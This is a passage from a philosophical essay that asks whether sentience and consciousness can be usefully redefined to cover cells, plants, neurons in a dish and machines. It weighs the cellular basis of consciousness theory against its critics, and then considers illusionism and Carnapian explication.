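Some writers try to prevent the misunderstanding by adding an explanation. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, offers one set of definitions for all living things and concludes that every organism has some degree of sentience. She explains that at the lowest levels "sentience" refers to a way of regulating behaviour, not to felt experience, and she lists bacteria in a table as having no subjective experience. *Plant emotion revisited* (2026) similarly credits plants with emotions that need not be conscious. With these explanations, the claims are easier to defend but no longer surprising.

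Machery considers the objection that a scientific definition of life would change the subject. He thinks the objection fails if the new definition agrees with ordinary judgement about clear cases, such as dogs and rocks. That test is too easy for consciousness, because the dispute is about the cases between the clear ones. DishBrain's definition of sentience includes an awake adult and can exclude an ordinary thermostat, which doesn't adapt. It therefore passes the test, but it may still have changed the subject.

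A better test of a definition is whether the conclusions people usually draw from the word still follow. If neurons in a dish were sentient in the ordinary sense, the experimenters would have to ask whether the unpredictable stimulation hurt the neurons. The fact that the neurons respond adaptively is not a reason to ask that.

### The claim that every cell is conscious

The psychologist Arthur Reber, the plant biologist František Baluška and their collaborators hold that all living things, and only living things, are conscious. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) call this view the cellular basis of consciousness. They point out that bacteria find their way, store information, cooperate and seem to make decisions. They argue that anyone who thinks consciousness began later faces an "emergentist's dilemma". Someone who thinks birds were the first conscious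 animals, for example, would have to explain how birds' neurons produced experience when their ancestors' neurons had not.

The argument from behaviour depends on Reber and colleagues treating "sentience", "consciousness" and "cognition" as loose synonyms, which they consider an advantage because it avoids arguments about definitions. In *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) object that a system can process information without feeling anything. This objection is decisive against the argument, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Chemotaxis is good evidence of cognition in the broad sense, but inferring feeling from cognition requires a further step that Reber and colleagues don't supply. Reber had earlier conceded that critics were right to say he had provided no supporting data, and offered what he called a partial remedy.

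Robinson and colleagues also dispute some of the evidence. When two changes usually occur together, such as changes in temperature and oxygen, bacteria that detect one can prepare for the other. Natural selection produced this link over many generations, so the individual cell didn't learn it, although it looks like associative learning. Reber and colleagues ask why plants would respond to anaesthetics if they felt no pain. Robinson and colleagues answer that these drugs act on ion channels and other structures that plants and animals share. Poppies release morphine when an animal breaks the tissue that stores it, and the drug sedates the animal, not the plant. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025) adds that even single cells can respond to anaesthetics, which is compatible with the cellular theory but doesn't establish it.

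Other parts of the rebuttal are weaker. Robinson and colleagues argue that a bacterium makes no real choice because its present state determines what it does, and that a fairly simple set of equations describes the process. But the present state of a brain may also determine what a person does, and physiologists use equations to describe how neurons fire. Robinson and colleagues also say that all the standard theories restrict consciousness to creatures with brains, but by their own summary, IIT attributes some consciousness to simple, nonliving systems.

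Woodruff makes a better argument in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*. Genetic mechanisms explain how bacteria navigate, and adding sentience explains nothing more. Sentience might also add nothing to a complete account of the human brain, but each of us has a separate reason to believe in human experience.

The emergentist's dilemma is much weaker if borderline consciousness is possible, since experience could then have appeared gradually. Mallatt and Feinberg, in *Consciousness is not inherent in but emergent from life*, note that evolution often produces new features. *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) holds that single cells sense their surroundings without being sentient. Both accounts still have to explain how nervous systems came to produce feelings. But Reber and colleagues admit that they have the same difficulty, because they have to explain how the first cell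 became conscious. Life presumably developed from chemistry gradually, so there is no obvious reason for consciousness to have begun suddenly with the first cell.

Their theory also makes the definition of consciousness depend on the definition of life, which biologists don't have. It gives no clear answer for a virus, or for a laboratory mixture that copies itself but can't live on its own.

Reber and colleagues give three requirements for a machine to be conscious: a boundary, a way of combining information across the whole system, and a memory that the system can use. A robot with a casing, a central processor and a memory chip seems to meet all three. They exclude it because they require the boundary to be a cell membrane and, more generally, because they count only living cells. In 2025 the group argued against conscious AI in *Biological mechanisms contradict AI consciousness*. Their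 verdict may be right, but the three requirements don't support it unless someone explains why a membrane can do what a casing can't.

Each side complains about the other's use of words. Baluška and Mancuso (2020), in *Plants are alive*, accuse their critics of relying on terminological "prohibitions" instead of data. Mallatt and Robinson, with several co-authors, accuse defenders of plant sentience of "confusingly redefining accepted cognitive terms". Baluška and Mancuso are right that forbidding a word proves nothing about plants, but the complaint about redefinition matters more to the cellular theory. Every biologist can accept that bacteria are conscious if the word only means doing what bacteria are known to do, but experiments on their behaviour have not shown that being a bacterium feels like something.

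### What a useful definition has to keep

Illusionists would say this last question matters less than people think. Keith Frankish, like Dennett before him, argues that phenomenal consciousness does not exist and that people believe in it because of how the brain represents its own activity. Pain is still real in the sense that it captures attention and makes people protect an injury. A definition would then need to cover only those functions and whatever process convinces a system that it has something more. A bacterium probably has no such conviction, because it has no evident way of representing itself. A language model produces fluent statements of this conviction, but may only be repeating ours. On this view, the boundary could be as vague as that of baldness, and a functional definition would leave nothing out. But seeming to oneself to be in pain appears to be a way of feeling pain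 already. Frankish replies that the seeming is a representation that need not itself be felt, but few of his opponents accept this.

Carnap offers a less drastic solution, in which an explication only has to be useful and a word can have more than one. Machery's collection of competing definitions would then be a normal result. This seems right for intelligence, where researchers can keep separate measures of learning, search and reward, and drop any that don't prove useful.

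A measure that covers cells, people and machines would be worth having if it supported laws that hold for all of them. One candidate comes from Mattingly's group, which found that the information *E. coli* acquires limits how fast it can climb a gradient. A similar limit should apply to a dog or a robot following a scent. Such a law would justify grouping the three together, regardless of whether people would ordinarily call a bacterium intelligent.

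For consciousness, the answer depends on what the definition is for. A definition based on adaptive responses may help an engineer who wants to train neurons in a dish, but it doesn't help someone decide whether an animal needs an anaesthetic unless there is evidence that adaptive responses and feelings occur together. Most people who ask about consciousness are asking about feeling, so a definition that leaves it out doesn't address their question.
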